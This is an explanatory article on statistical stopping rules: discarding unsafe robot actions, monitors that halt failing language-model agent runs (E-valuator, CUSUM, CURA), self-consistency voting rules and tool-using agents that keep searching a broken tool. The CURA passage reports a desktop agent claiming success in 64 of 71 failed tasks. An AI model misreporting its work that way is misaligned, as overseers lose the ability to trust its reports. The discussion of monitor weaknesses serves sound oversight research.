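### Discarding unsafe actions

An agent in an unfamiliar environment may not know which of its actions are safe. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, use a one-sided test to find out. Each action has a fixed but unknown chance of causing damage every time the agent takes it. The designer sets a limit μ on that chance, a margin ε below the limit, and a tolerance α for discarding safe actions. For the jar-packing robot, the procedure is:

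1. Pick a grip at random from those still on the list, and use it.
2. If the jar breaks, add log(μ/(μ − ε)) to that grip's evidence. If it doesn't, subtract log((1 − μ + ε)/(1 − μ)).
3. If the evidence has reached log(1/α), remove the grip from the list. Return to step 1.

In one of the paper's examples, the limit is 10%, the margin is 2 percentage points and α is 5%. These values give the gambler's bets described above, so each broken jar adds 0.223, each intact jar subtracts 0.022, and the threshold is 3.0.

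If a grip breaks at most 8% of jars, Ville's inequality guarantees that the robot will keep it with probability at least 95%, however long it works. The paper proves this by a change of measure, as Wald did. The robot is certain to eventually discard any grip that breaks 10% or more, because the evidence against such a grip rises on average. There is no guarantee between 8% and 10%, but the evidence rises on average for any grip that breaks more than 9.0% of jars, so the robot will eventually discard some grips that meet the 10% limit.

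Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, define exposure as the number of times an agent takes an unsafe action, whether or not damage follows. Both papers bound the expected exposure for each unsafe action by

1 + log(1/α) / divergence,

where the divergence is between damage rates of μ and μ − ε. For the robot this is 1,184 uses. The bound is slightly too low, because its proof treats the last use as an average one, whereas the robot only ever discards a grip just after breaking a jar. Allowing for a full upward step at the end raises the bound to 1,271.

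The total exposure is therefore limited however long the agent operates. An agent that looks for the best action has no such limit, because it has to keep trying inferior actions, though less and less often. Finding out whether an action breaks too many jars is easier than finding the one that breaks the fewest. But the robot never learns that its search is over, and a grip still on the list may be unsafe.

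### Evidence that costs damage

The robot learns that a grip is unsafe only by breaking jars. With a margin of 2 points, it must break at least 14 jars before it can discard a grip, even if that grip breaks every jar. A wider margin makes the test faster but protects fewer safe grips. The table uses a limit of 10% and an α of 5%.

| Margin | Protected grips break at most | Fewest broken jars before discarding | Bound on mean uses of a grip that breaks 10% | Bound on mean jars it breaks |
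| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points | 8% | 14 | 1,271 | 127 |
| 5 points | 5% | 5 | 179 | 18 |
| 8 points | 2% | 2 | 55 | 5.5 |

If the designer tolerates no damage, the robot can discard a grip at the first broken jar, since a perfectly safe grip would never break one. Each unsafe grip then breaks exactly one jar. But a grip that breaks one jar in 10,000 will stay in use for 10,000 jars on average.

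In simulations with a thousand actions, a larger α or a wider margin reduced exposure but removed more safe actions. Castellano and colleagues accept that damage during training is unavoidable, because the agent starts with no model of its environment. The method suits replaceable losses, such as broken jars in a warehouse, but not a catastrophe that can happen only once, such as a collision that kills someone, because the evidence comes with the harm that the test should prevent. A designer could collect evidence from a simulator or from near misses instead, but the guarantee would then cover only those, and the designer would need a separate argument that the real hazard behaves the same way.

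### When damage comes later

An action can be harmless itself but leave the agent with no safe way to continue, as when a car drives too fast toward a wall. The 2021 paper extends the zero-tolerance rule to this case. The agent keeps a table of every combination of situation and action, and marks a combination as unsafe if it causes damage or leads to a situation where every action is already marked. The marks spread backwards from the crash to the earlier choices that made it possible.

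The expected number of trials needed to find every unsafe combination is at most

(L + 1) × (N/ρ) × log(N + 1),

where N is the number of combinations, ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of moving from one situation to another, and L is the longest delay before damage can appear. The paper's simulated robot has 28,224 combinations. Even if every move has a predictable result, so that ρ is 1, each extra step of delay adds about 289,000 trials to the bound. The researchers acknowledge that the bound is loose.

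The simulated robot learned its table over two million episodes, each ending after 100 steps or at a collision. An agent that used the table while learning to reach a goal succeeded in all 100 test runs, compared with 49 for an ordinary agent after 50,000 episodes. The comparison favors the first agent because it benefited from far more experience, including the collisions that filled the table.

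### Stopping agent runs that will fail

E-valuator applies a one-sided test to software agents built on language models. Such an agent works through a task in steps, such as searching for documents and then answering a question. After each step, a verifier, often another language model, scores how well the run is going. The null hypothesis is that the run will succeed, and rejecting it raises an alarm that stops the run.

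The evidence is the likelihood ratio of all the scores so far, with "the run will fail" in the numerator and "the run will succeed" in the denominator. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate it with a separate classifier for each step, as in the density ratio methods described earlier. If the estimate were exact, it would be an e-process, and a threshold of 1/α would be enough. Because it isn't exact, they choose the threshold from data:

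1. Collect finished runs, and record whether each succeeded. Use half of them to train the classifiers.
2. For every successful run in the other half, record the highest value that the estimated ratio reached at any step.
3. Set the threshold high enough that only a small share of these peaks exceed it, with an allowance for the limited number of runs.

Suppose there are 100 successful runs in the second half, and the designer wants 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 10%. The threshold is then the 96th-lowest peak, so four runs exceed it rather than ten. This guarantee holds even if the classifiers are poor, although the monitor then catches fewer failures. It also covers repeated checking, because each peak comes from a complete run. Strict targets need a lot of data. With the settings in the paper's experiments, a 1% target requires at least 765 successful runs to set the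 threshold alone, and with fewer the monitor never raises an alarm.

The researchers tested the method on six datasets. The table gives results at a permitted false-alarm rate of 40% for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents.

| Rule | Failing runs caught | Successful runs stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold based on 1/α | 84% | 41% |
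| Raw verifier score below 0.4 | 84% | 60% |
| Verifier score, threshold chosen from peaks | 36% | 12% |

The raw score caught slightly more failures than E-valuator but stopped almost twice as many successful runs. The rule based on 1/α slightly exceeded its false alarm limit here and also exceeded it on several other datasets, probably because of errors in the estimated ratio. Choosing a threshold for the verifier score from whole runs caught less than half as many failures as E-valuator, partly because the threshold was stricter than it needed to be, with a false alarm rate well below the permitted 40%.

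On MATH, a set of competition problems, the agent answered 57% correctly without a monitor. When a monitor stopped runs early, the agent answered 49% correctly and used 84% as many tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes). This is a small gain over skipping 14% of the problems at random, which would also have left about 49% correct, using 86% of the tokens. The gain was clearer on the best dataset, where the agent kept up to 90% of its original accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

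### Which runs the guarantee protects

E-valuator's α limits how often the monitor stops a run that would have succeeded. It doesn't limit how many failing runs the monitor misses, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy any α. It also doesn't limit the share of alarms that are wrong. If nine runs in ten would succeed, a monitor with the HotpotQA rates would be wrong in nearly four out of five alarms.

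Sadhuka and colleagues note that a designer can swap the hypotheses to control missed failures instead. The null hypothesis is then that the run will fail, and the monitor clears a run only when there is strong evidence that it will succeed. This is safer when a failure could do serious harm, but to set the threshold, the designer needs enough labelled failures that resemble those that will occur in use.

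The guarantee also assumes that future successful runs resemble those used for calibration. Suppose 90% of the successful calibration runs were on easy tasks, where the monitor stops 2% of successes, and 10% were on hard tasks, where it stops 50%. The overall false-alarm rate is 6.8%. If users bring harder tasks, so that half of the successful runs are on hard ones, the rate rises to 26% without any change in the agent or the monitor. In the paper's experiments, the calibration and test runs always came from the same dataset, so the results don't show how large this effect is in practice.

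A simpler monitor may work as well. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that raises an alarm at the first score below a fixed cut-off, set using complete successful runs. On MATH, it caught about as many wrong solutions as E-valuator's calibrated version and flagged them much earlier, about halfway through the solution. The paper measures delay only for the wrong solutions that a monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases late can look slower. E-valuator's calibrated version caught the most failures in conversations where people tried to provoke harmful answers, while the simple cut-off did best on another set of harmful outputs. With a threshold of 1/α, E-valuator exceeded its permitted false-alarm rate on one model at targets of 5% and 10%.

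The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of rule. At a permitted false-alarm rate of about 30%, monitors caught over 90% of wrong solutions when the scores came from a verifier trained on mathematics, but about half when the score was the language model's own confidence in its words.

### Hazards that begin midway

The tests so far assume that an action is unsafe, or a run is going to fail, from the start. But a hazard can also appear later, as when someone leaves a crate in a clear aisle. An ordinary running total then responds slowly because new readings must first cancel the old evidence, as in the earlier example where someone removed a crate.

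The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

S_0 = 0, and S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + Z_t).

Here Z_t is the log-likelihood ratio of the latest reading, and the alarm sounds when S_t reaches a threshold h. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes S_t as the largest total obtainable by starting the count at any earlier reading. The test therefore works even when the hazard's start time is unknown.

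But the test has another chance of a false alarm each time the total returns to zero. If it runs long enough, a false alarm is certain, so Ville's bound doesn't apply with a fixed threshold. Designers instead control the average time between false alarms. The table gives exact figures for a robot whose sensor is right 70% of the time, with the delay counted from a total of zero.

| Lead required | Mean readings to a false alarm | Mean readings to detect an obstacle |
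| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 115 | 8.2 |
| 6 | 687 | 13.1 |
| 8 | 3,820 | 18.1 |

At ten readings a second, a lead of eight gives a false alarm about every six minutes and detects an obstacle in 1.8 seconds. Raising the lead by two makes false alarms less than a fifth as frequent and adds half a second to the delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) reports lower bounds on the delay of any detector, and that CUSUM reaches them in the limit of rare false alarms.

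This performance depends on knowing how the hazard affects the readings. If a thin cable in the aisle raises the share of red readings from 30% to only 40%, the evidence still falls on average, and with a lead of eight the mean delay grows from 18 readings to 329. *Many Steps into One* (2026) cites a published theorem that the delay is infinite in such cases, and questions a step in its proof. This robot's delay is finite because a chance run of red readings will eventually set off the alarm, but the delay grows exponentially with the threshold.

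Engineers often use CUSUM without a likelihood ratio. *CUSP* (2026) applies it this way to an off-road vehicle approaching a hazard. The software scores the danger in each camera frame, subtracts the usual score and a fixed allowance, and adds the result to a running total. The effect of a single high score soon fades, but a lasting rise pushes the total up to the alarm threshold. The usual score and the threshold are set for each site from a short warm-up drive. If a hazard were present throughout that drive, the system would treat it as normal.

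*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) uses CUSUM to monitor an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent failed 71 of 361 tasks and claimed success in 64 of those failures, so its own reports were little help in detecting them. The monitor adds up signs of trouble, such as phrases like "not working" in the agent's reasoning, unusually long steps and unexpected changes on the screen. As in E-valuator, the designer sets the threshold using complete successful runs, and can therefore limit the chance of a false alarm per run even though CUSUM repeatedly restarts.

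With a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%, the monitor caught 42.3% of failures and stopped 6.6% of successful runs. Half of these alarms came at least 31 steps before the run ended. In a direct comparison at the same permitted rate, the monitor caught 41% of failures, while an alarm based only on the number of tokens used caught 34%, so much of the signal was that failing runs tend to be long. Kumar and colleagues found the monitor weak on fast, quiet failures, which end before much evidence can build up.

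## Deciding when a language model has sampled or reasoned enough

A language model needs a rule for when to stop working on a question and answer it, just as an outside monitor needs a rule for when to stop an agent. The model can produce several separate answers to the question or extend a single chain of reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Either way, generating more text takes time and money.

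Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. The self-consistency method samples many answers and submits the most common one. Programs often take a fixed 40 or 64 samples per question, even when the first ten all agree. A stopping rule ends the sampling once one answer has a large enough lead.

### ConSol

Lee, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CONSOL*, apply Wald's test to this problem. Their method, ConSol, compares only the two most common answers so far. If the model gives them with probabilities p_1 and p_2, the leader's share is

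p′ = p_1 / (p_1 + p_2).

The null hypothesis is that p′ is 0.5, so neither answer dominates. The alternative is that p′ is 0.5001. ConSol then works as follows.

1. Sample some answers and find the two most common.
2. Add log(0.5001/0.5) to the evidence for each copy of the leader, and log(0.4999/0.5), which is negative, for each copy of the runner-up. Ignore all other answers.
3. If the evidence has reached either of Wald's thresholds, or there are 256 samples, submit the leader. Otherwise return to step 1.

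ConSol's alternative of 0.5001 is very unusual. With more ordinary settings, such as an alternative of 0.6, an alpha of 5% and a beta of 10%, the test could stop only after at least sixteen identical answers in a row. Lee and colleagues wanted to detect smaller differences with fewer samples. They moved the alternative close to 0.5, which reduces the evidence from each answer to about 0.0002. They also kept alpha at 5% but raised beta to 0.949976, which lowers the upper threshold from 2.89 to 0.00048. Reaching that threshold takes a lead of 2.4 answers, so ConSol stops when one answer leads the runner-up by three.

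The tests used AIME24 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and GSM8K (school arithmetic). The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and o3-mini, the latter at three levels of reasoning effort. Adaptive consistency, an earlier stopping rule, ends sampling when the estimated probability that the leading answer is more common than the runner-up reaches 95%, or after 40 samples.

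| Questions and model | Accuracy, 40 samples | Accuracy, adaptive consistency | Accuracy, ConSol | Tokens saved, adaptive consistency | Tokens saved, ConSol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME24, o3-mini low | 70.0% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 47.9% | 63.9% |
| AIME24, o3-mini medium | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 62.8% | 84.8% |
| AIME24, o3-mini high | 96.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 64.6% | 84.5% |
| GPQA Diamond, o3-mini low | 68.2% | 67.2% | 66.7% | 70.1% | 86.2% |
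| GSM8K, GPT-4o mini | 94.2% | 94.2% | 93.5% | 82.8% | 88.6% |

ConSol greatly reduces sampling and loses little accuracy. The increase from 70% to 80% on AIME24 is probably not a real gain, since it amounts to only three of 30 problems. Lee and colleagues also tried a second version of the test, which averages over a range of alternatives. With the published settings, it also stops when one answer leads by three, yet it scored 76.7% on the same problems.

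The savings also depend on the baseline of 40 samples. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) replayed several stopping rules on 2,000 multiple-choice questions where the full vote had only 16 samples. A rule guaranteed never to change that vote's outcome saved 28.4% of the samples. Adaptive consistency saved 40.8% and changed the outcome on 0.3% of questions.

### What a lead of three guarantees

Lee and colleagues write that ConSol carefully controls false alarms, in which it declares a dominant answer when there is none, but its settings don't support this claim. Wald's exact bound on the false-alarm rate, alpha/(1 − beta), is 99.95% with a beta of 0.949976. If the program had named one answer in advance and tested it against a particular rival, the false-alarm rate would be 25%, because the test would stop when the named answer was either three ahead or one behind.

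ConSol tests whichever answer is ahead, rather than one chosen in advance. Because the leading answer has always appeared at least as often as any other, the evidence never falls far enough to reach the lower threshold within 256 samples. If two answers are equally likely, one will still get three ahead by chance, after nine samples on average, and ConSol will submit it as its answer.

Stopping at a lead of three votes works well in practice because the model gives one answer much more often than any other on most questions. If it gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, the rule selects the less common one in about one run in 700. That rises to 7.3% of runs with a 70% to 30% split and 23% with a 60% to 40% split. On one AIME24 problem, the second version of the test stopped after 63 samples, when the leading answer had nine votes and three others had six each. The leading answer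 was correct, but if two answers were equally common, fifteen votes would split 9 to 6 or more unevenly 61% of the time.

An e-process can provide the missing guarantee. The gambler from the jar example could bet that a named answer is more common than one rival. Each copy of the named answer multiplies the gambler's money by 1.4, and each copy of the rival multiplies it by 0.6. A 5% false-alarm rate requires reaching 20 dollars, which takes nine copies of the named answer in a row, three times as many as ConSol requires. *CITE* (2026) uses this kind of test to certify that a named answer is more common than every other answer, and its error bound holds no matter when the program stops. An earlier method, the Martingale Majority Certificate, sets a stricter condition, which an answer may fail if the other votes are scattered over many rare alternatives. *BARS* (2026) adds a sampling budget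 and the option of refusing to answer.

### Using what is known about answer frequencies

ConSol requires the same lead on every question. Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, adjust the rule to how concentrated the model's answers are likely to be. In the simplest version, the program knows the frequencies but not which answer has which. It might know that one answer comes up 70% of the time and another 30%. This is Wald's test between two simple hypotheses, and the program should stop when the lead reaches

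log((1 − δ)/δ) / log(p_1/(1 − p_1)), rounded up,

where δ is the permitted chance of picking the less common answer. With δ at 5%, the required lead is two for a split of 90% to 10%, four for 70% to 30%, and eight for 60% to 40%.

With more possible answers, the program has to consider every way of matching the observed answers to the known frequencies. Suppose the frequencies are 60%, 30% and 10%, and the samples so far are A, A and B. If A is the 60% answer and B the 30% one, the samples have probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.108. The other five matchings give probabilities of 0.036, 0.054, 0.009, 0.006 and 0.003. A is the 60% answer only in the first two matchings, so the posterior probability that A is the most common answer is (0.108 + 0.036)/0.216, or 67%. A third A would raise it to 81%.

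The number of matchings grows quickly and is already 40,320 for eight answers. Huang and colleagues therefore track only the counts of the two leading answers and combine the rest. They prove that this costs nothing in the limit of small δ, when the mean number of samples is about

log(1/δ) / [(p_1 − p_2) × log(p_1/p_2)].

As in the earlier formula for several hypotheses, the denominator is the average evidence per sample against the nearest rival, here the runner-up. If p_1 is 50% and p_2 is 20%, the best rule that doesn't know the frequencies needs about four times as many samples in this limit as the best rule that does.

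The advantage is smaller at ordinary error rates. The table shows a simulation with eight possible answers and lists the frequencies of the two most common.

| Confidence required | Known frequencies: most common answer found | Mean samples | Adaptive consistency: most common answer found | Mean samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 94.1% | 10.1 | 97.8% | 16.7 |
| 95% | 96.4% | 12.4 | 99.5% | 24.6 |
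| 99% | 99.2% | 18.1 | 100.0% | 44.1 |

In each row the new rule needs far fewer samples, partly because adaptive consistency is more accurate than required. At similar accuracies (99.2% and 99.5%), the new rule takes 18.1 samples and adaptive consistency takes 24.6, so knowing the frequencies saves about a quarter of the samples.

In practice, nobody knows the frequencies for a new question. Huang and colleagues use those from other questions in the same dataset as a prior, and the program estimates whether the question is easy or hard as it samples. They tested this on recorded answers from three models. When 95% confidence was required on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the program stopped after a single sample for two of the models. The first sample from those models matched their most common answer more than 95% of the time on average, so the rule met its target,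 but it could not identify the few questions on which a model's answers varied. When 99% confidence was required, the program took 5 to 9 samples, compared with 8 to 12 for adaptive consistency.

### The most frequent answer can be wrong

All these rules test whether an answer is the one the model gives most often, not whether it is correct. On CommonsenseQA, adaptive consistency at its two strictest settings always found the most common answer of Qwen-2.5-72B, an open-weight model, but 12.4% of those answers were wrong. Huang and colleagues leave open how to extend their method to cases where the most common answer is wrong.

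Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer 70% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time. The program samples until one answer leads by a fixed number of votes.

| Lead required | Mean samples | Chance of submitting the most common answer | Chance of submitting the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 6.4 | 92.7% | 7.3% |
| 4 | 9.3 | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 17.4 | 99.7% | 0.3% |

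These are the same figures as for the robot whose sensor is right 70% of the time, except that here the most common answer is wrong. The procedure works as Wald intended when used to find the most common answer. But a single sample would have given the right answer 30% of the time, and a stricter threshold nearly eliminates that chance.

Voting can still raise average accuracy if the most common answer is usually right. More votes can also help at first and then do harm. Suppose the model answers half the questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 45% of the time, with only one possible wrong answer to each question. A single sample is right 67.5% of the time on average. Requiring a lead of two votes raises this to 69.4%, because accuracy on the easy questions improves quickly. Requiring a lead of four lowers it to 65.5%, because the easy questions have almost no room left to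 improve, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites earlier research that found this rise and fall in real systems and attributed it to a mixture of easy and hard questions.

A program could avoid the problem if it could identify which questions to vote on. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two possible warning signs in a few samples from small models answering hard science questions. Neither the share of samples that agreed nor the model's uncertainty about each word identified the questions where voting did harm.

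Agreement between samples is good evidence of correctness when wrong samples rarely give the same answer. Suppose each sample is right 60% of the time, and two wrong samples match 10% of the time. If two samples agree, they are right with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16 × 0.1), or 96%. If wrong samples match half the time, this probability falls to 82%.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with their reasoning mode on and off, using 74,944 samples from five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match when the model reasoned before answering. The effect on overall accuracy was smaller than this suggests, because reasoning also left fewer questions on which a vote could make a difference. In 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, no scheme for weighting votes by the model's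 confidence reliably beat a plain majority vote.

### Stopping within one chain of reasoning

Sampling restarts the model each time, but a program can also stop a single chain of reasoning early. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (Oh and Lee, 2026) does this for agents that reason before every action. Its system, StreamStop, checks the reasoning every 16 tokens. At each check, a small language model reads the text so far, and a small network trained on that model's output decides whether to wait for more text or stop. If the network decides to stop, the agent's own model chooses an action from the unfinished reasoning.

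To train the network, Oh and Lee recorded complete chains of reasoning and had the agent's model choose an action at every checkpoint. An action gets a label of 1 if it matches the action chosen after full reasoning, and 0 if it doesn't. Stopping at checkpoint t earns

γ^t × label,

where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Because the recordings show what would have happened at every checkpoint, the training can calculate the average reward of a stopping rule exactly. It avoids the difficulty that faced the agents in the guessing game, which had to discover the value of waiting by trial and error.

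The discount determines how much a longer chain must improve agreement. Let ρ_1 and ρ_2 be the probabilities of agreement at checkpoints t_1 and t_2. Waiting for the later one is worthwhile if

(log ρ_2 − log ρ_1) / (t_2 − t_1) ≥ −log γ.

With γ at 0.99, ten more checkpoints (160 tokens) are worthwhile only if they raise the probability of agreement by a factor of at least about 1.106, for example from 80% to 88.5%. With γ at 0.98, the factor is 1.22, so the probability would have to rise from 80% to 98%. Once it is above 90.4%, no improvement could justify ten more checkpoints, even with γ at 0.99. Oh and Lee trained the network on a range of discounts, so a designer can change this trade-off without retraining.

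StreamStop was tested in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science tasks. The table compares its success rates and reasoning tokens per episode at γ = 0.99 with those for the largest fixed budget tested.

| Task and model | Full reasoning | StreamStop | Fixed budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebShop, Qwen3.8 | 43.0%, 5,945 tokens | 42.8%, 3,464 tokens | 39.0%, 3,348 tokens |
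| WebShop, Nemotron 3 Nano | 34.5%, 5,374 tokens | 36.3%, 3,263 tokens | 31.5%, 1,897 tokens |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen3.8 | 52.1%, 45,380 tokens | 49.2%, 21,665 tokens | 49.0%, 14,628 tokens |
| ScienceWorld, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 47.1%, 10,980 tokens | 46.1%, 8,977 tokens | 45.4%, 6,500 tokens |

The first row is the best evidence for StreamStop, because the fixed budget used almost as many tokens and succeeded less often. In ScienceWorld, the fixed budget did about as well with roughly 30% fewer tokens. Most differences in success are small compared with the variation between repeated runs.

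StreamStop learns to predict the action the model would take after full reasoning, which may not be the right one. If the model has the right action after 200 tokens and later switches to a wrong one, the right action gets a label of 0 and the wrong one gets a 1. Oh and Lee acknowledge that the reference action can be wrong and reduce the risk by training only on successful episodes. The labels also treat all disagreements alike, so buying the wrong product counts the same as opening the wrong page.

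Other stopping rules prompt the model for a provisional answer at intervals and end its reasoning when that answer stops changing. Each answer draws on the same text as the one before, so an early mistake can affect them all. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) describes agreement among these answers as a sign that one line of reasoning hasn't changed its answer, not as corroboration from several. It also reports an extensive search of these rules, with criteria fixed in advance, and concludes that stricter settings don't solve the problem.

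### Confidence that rises with length

A model's confidence can also rise while its answer stays wrong. In *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat*, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) studied a small on-device model that hands over to a larger one when its uncertainty is high. They measured uncertainty by perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probabilities to the words it produces.

In one experiment on GSM8K, researchers selected the problems that the small model got wrong after full reasoning and measured its perplexity as it reasoned. Average perplexity fell as the reasoning continued. At the point partway through where their system would have stopped the reasoning, perplexity was still above the threshold for handing over, so the larger model would have taken the problem. By the end, perplexity was below the threshold, and the small model would have submitted its wrong answer.

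Confidence may still be useful after long reasoning. Perplexity may also fall on problems the model gets right, perhaps even faster, so a lower threshold for longer reasoning could still separate these problems from the ones it gets wrong. But a designer can't expect a threshold set on short chains of reasoning to work on long ones. Farzaneh and Simeone therefore choose the stopping point and the hand-over threshold together, using complete runs.

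In the GSM8K tests, the small model alone was right 85.2% of the time. With full reasoning, it handed 8% of problems to the larger model, and the combined system was right 86.4% of the time. With reasoning cut to an average of 18 tokens, it handed over 26%, and the system was right 89.0% of the time. Some of this gain must come from using the larger model more often, since that model alone was right 90.6% of the time.

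### What more text can and cannot reveal

Separate samples are independent observations of how often the model gives each answer, but not of which answer is correct, because every sample comes from the same model and the same question. If the model learned a false fact in training, all of its samples can repeat it.

Suppose a user asks whether a shop has a particular lamp in stock today, and the model has no access to the shop's records. The model is equally likely to give any particular answer whether or not the lamp is in stock. Every sample therefore has a likelihood ratio of one, and even a thousand "yes" samples are no evidence about the lamp.

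Mathematics is different because the question already contains everything needed to answer it. Reasoning improves accuracy on such problems because a longer calculation can reach a correct answer that a quick guess would miss. But each step depends on the steps before it. If the third line is wrong, ten more lines that are consistent with it don't make it more likely to be true.

Repeated sampling can justify only limited confidence that an answer is correct. Suppose that when a model gives one answer 70% of the time, that answer is correct on 80% of questions. With enough samples, a program can be almost certain that the answer's share is 70%, but the chance that the answer is correct remains 80% however many more samples it draws.

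A check that doesn't depend on the model's own judgment, such as running a program the model wrote, can change the odds that the leading answer is right even when extra samples can't. Suppose the check accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If it rejects the leading answer, the odds that the answer is right fall from 4:1 to about 2:9, or from an 80% chance to about 18%. Repeating an identical check would add no evidence.

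After rejecting an answer, the program still needs a better one. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) separates two requirements: a correct alternative must be among the sampled answers, and the program must be able to recognize it or produce one itself. The paper also keeps separate counts of the wrong answers an override corrects and the right answers it spoils. In a thousand questions like those above, the check would reject 180 of the 200 wrong answers but also 40 of the 800 right ones. Overriding all 220 would improve accuracy only if more than 40 of the replacements were right.

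## Waiting, searching further or handing over in tool-using agents

A language model with a tool that searches a shop's records can find out whether a lamp is in stock, which it couldn't do by reasoning for longer. After a search that finds nothing useful, the agent can rephrase the query and try again, answer with what it has, or hand the decision over. One useless result is only weak evidence that the tool has stopped working, but the evidence is strong after ten in a row, so the agent needs a threshold for giving up on the tool.

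### A search tool that fails on purpose

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested whether agents apply such a threshold. They used questions from HotpotQA and gave each question its own knowledge base of ten paragraphs, two of which held the necessary facts. The agent could search, look up a keyword in the current article or submit an answer, and it could take at most eight actions. The researchers made the tool fail by replacing its result with a paragraph from another question's knowledge base.

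The tool followed one of six patterns. It worked throughout, failed throughout, failed from the third result onward, or failed for the first one, two or three results and then recovered. An agent that gave up at the first useless result would miss the recoveries, and one that never gave up would use every action on a broken tool. The success rates below are averages over all six patterns unless stated otherwise.

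The researchers also had to separate an agent's judgment of a result from its next action. Before each action, they copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the last result was useful. The agent never saw the question or the reply, so asking could not change its behavior.

They tested seven agents. Four used open-weight models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B), two used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and the seventh was Search-R1, whose developers had used reinforcement learning to train it to search.

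### Judged useless, then searched again

Wherever the researchers recorded judgments, the models called 97–100% of a failing tool's results useless. Most of them judged real results differently. When a search first returned a paragraph with the necessary facts, four models called it useful 77–98% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 57% of the time. Search-R1, however, also called 89% of real results useless.

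These judgments had little effect on what the agents did. After five judgments of "useless" in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Qwen3-8B answered 1 of 292, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1 of 284 and Qwen3-32B answered 19 of 284. On the remaining questions, they almost always kept searching until they ran out of actions.

The models would have answered more questions correctly by stopping. When the researchers made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer at that point, it was right on 114 of the 284 questions, using information from its training. The three smallest models were right 15–17% of the time if they answered then, and at most 7% of the time if they continued.

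An agent might keep searching because it expects the next search to succeed. To test this, Zhang and colleagues asked the three smallest models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing. Qwen2.5-7B overestimated the value of answering immediately, while Llama-3.1-8B underestimated it. By Llama-3.1-8B's own estimates, answering immediately was the better choice at 595 points, but it answered at only 32 of them.

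### Comparing histories at the same step

An agent that answers after five useless results may be responding to those results, or it may always answer at the sixth action. If the tool fails from the start, these two behaviors look the same because the number of useless results rises with each action. A simulated agent that always stopped at its sixth action scored +0.50 on a simple index that compares stopping after four or five failures with stopping after one or two.

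Zhang and colleagues therefore compared histories of equal length. Suppose an agent has seen five results.

- In history A, it judged all five useless.
- In history B, it judged the second one useful and the other four useless.

The latest result was useless in both histories, but A ends with five useless results in a row and B with three. The researchers subtracted the share of agents that answered in histories like B from the share that answered in histories like A. They did this separately after three, four, five and six results, then took a weighted average of the differences.

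This time-matched contrast is zero for an agent that stops based on elapsed time or at the deadline, and positive for one that stops because useless results have accumulated. It is negative if the agent answers more often when it has an earlier useful result, which can be sensible, so a negative contrast alone doesn't prove that the agent ignores useless results. In a separate regression that controlled for earlier useful results, each further useless result changed the three smallest models' probability of answering by −0.02 to −0.01, so they were no more likely to stop.

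### Telling the agent more

The basic instructions left out the number of actions and the fact that an unanswered question would count as wrong, so an agent following them had some reason to keep searching. Zhang and colleagues tried several additions to the instructions and a rule that the surrounding program enforced. Each table cell gives the success rate, then the time-matched contrast.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
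| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic instructions | 19.2%, −0.11 | 26.3%, −0.02 | 44.8%, −0.06 | 50.9%, −0.07 |
| Budget of eight actions stated | 32.8%, −0.18 | 31.2%, −0.10 | 46.4%, −0.20 | 58.1%, 0.00 |
| Budget and price per search stated | 32.6%, −0.18 | 31.7%, −0.17 | 45.8%, −0.19 | 57.5%, +0.09 |
| Rule of five stated | 20.6%, −0.31 | 26.7%, +0.09 | 43.9%, −0.18 | 52.6%, +0.08 |
| Rule of five enforced | 23.7%, +0.33 | 32.8%, +0.37 | 47.4%, +0.33 | 57.2%, +0.33 |
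| Budget stated and rule enforced | 37.5%, +0.21 | 33.7%, +0.27 | 47.8%, +0.20 | 57.8%, +0.19 |

Telling the models their action budget raised success for all four, but the three smallest mostly waited until their last action to answer. On a permanently failing tool, 51–79% of their answers came on the eighth and final action. When the researchers doubled the budget to sixteen actions, the typical answer moved to the sixteenth. Qwen3-8B then made 12.0 searches and lookups per question instead of 5.8, and its success on the failing tool went from 20.3% to 18.3%.

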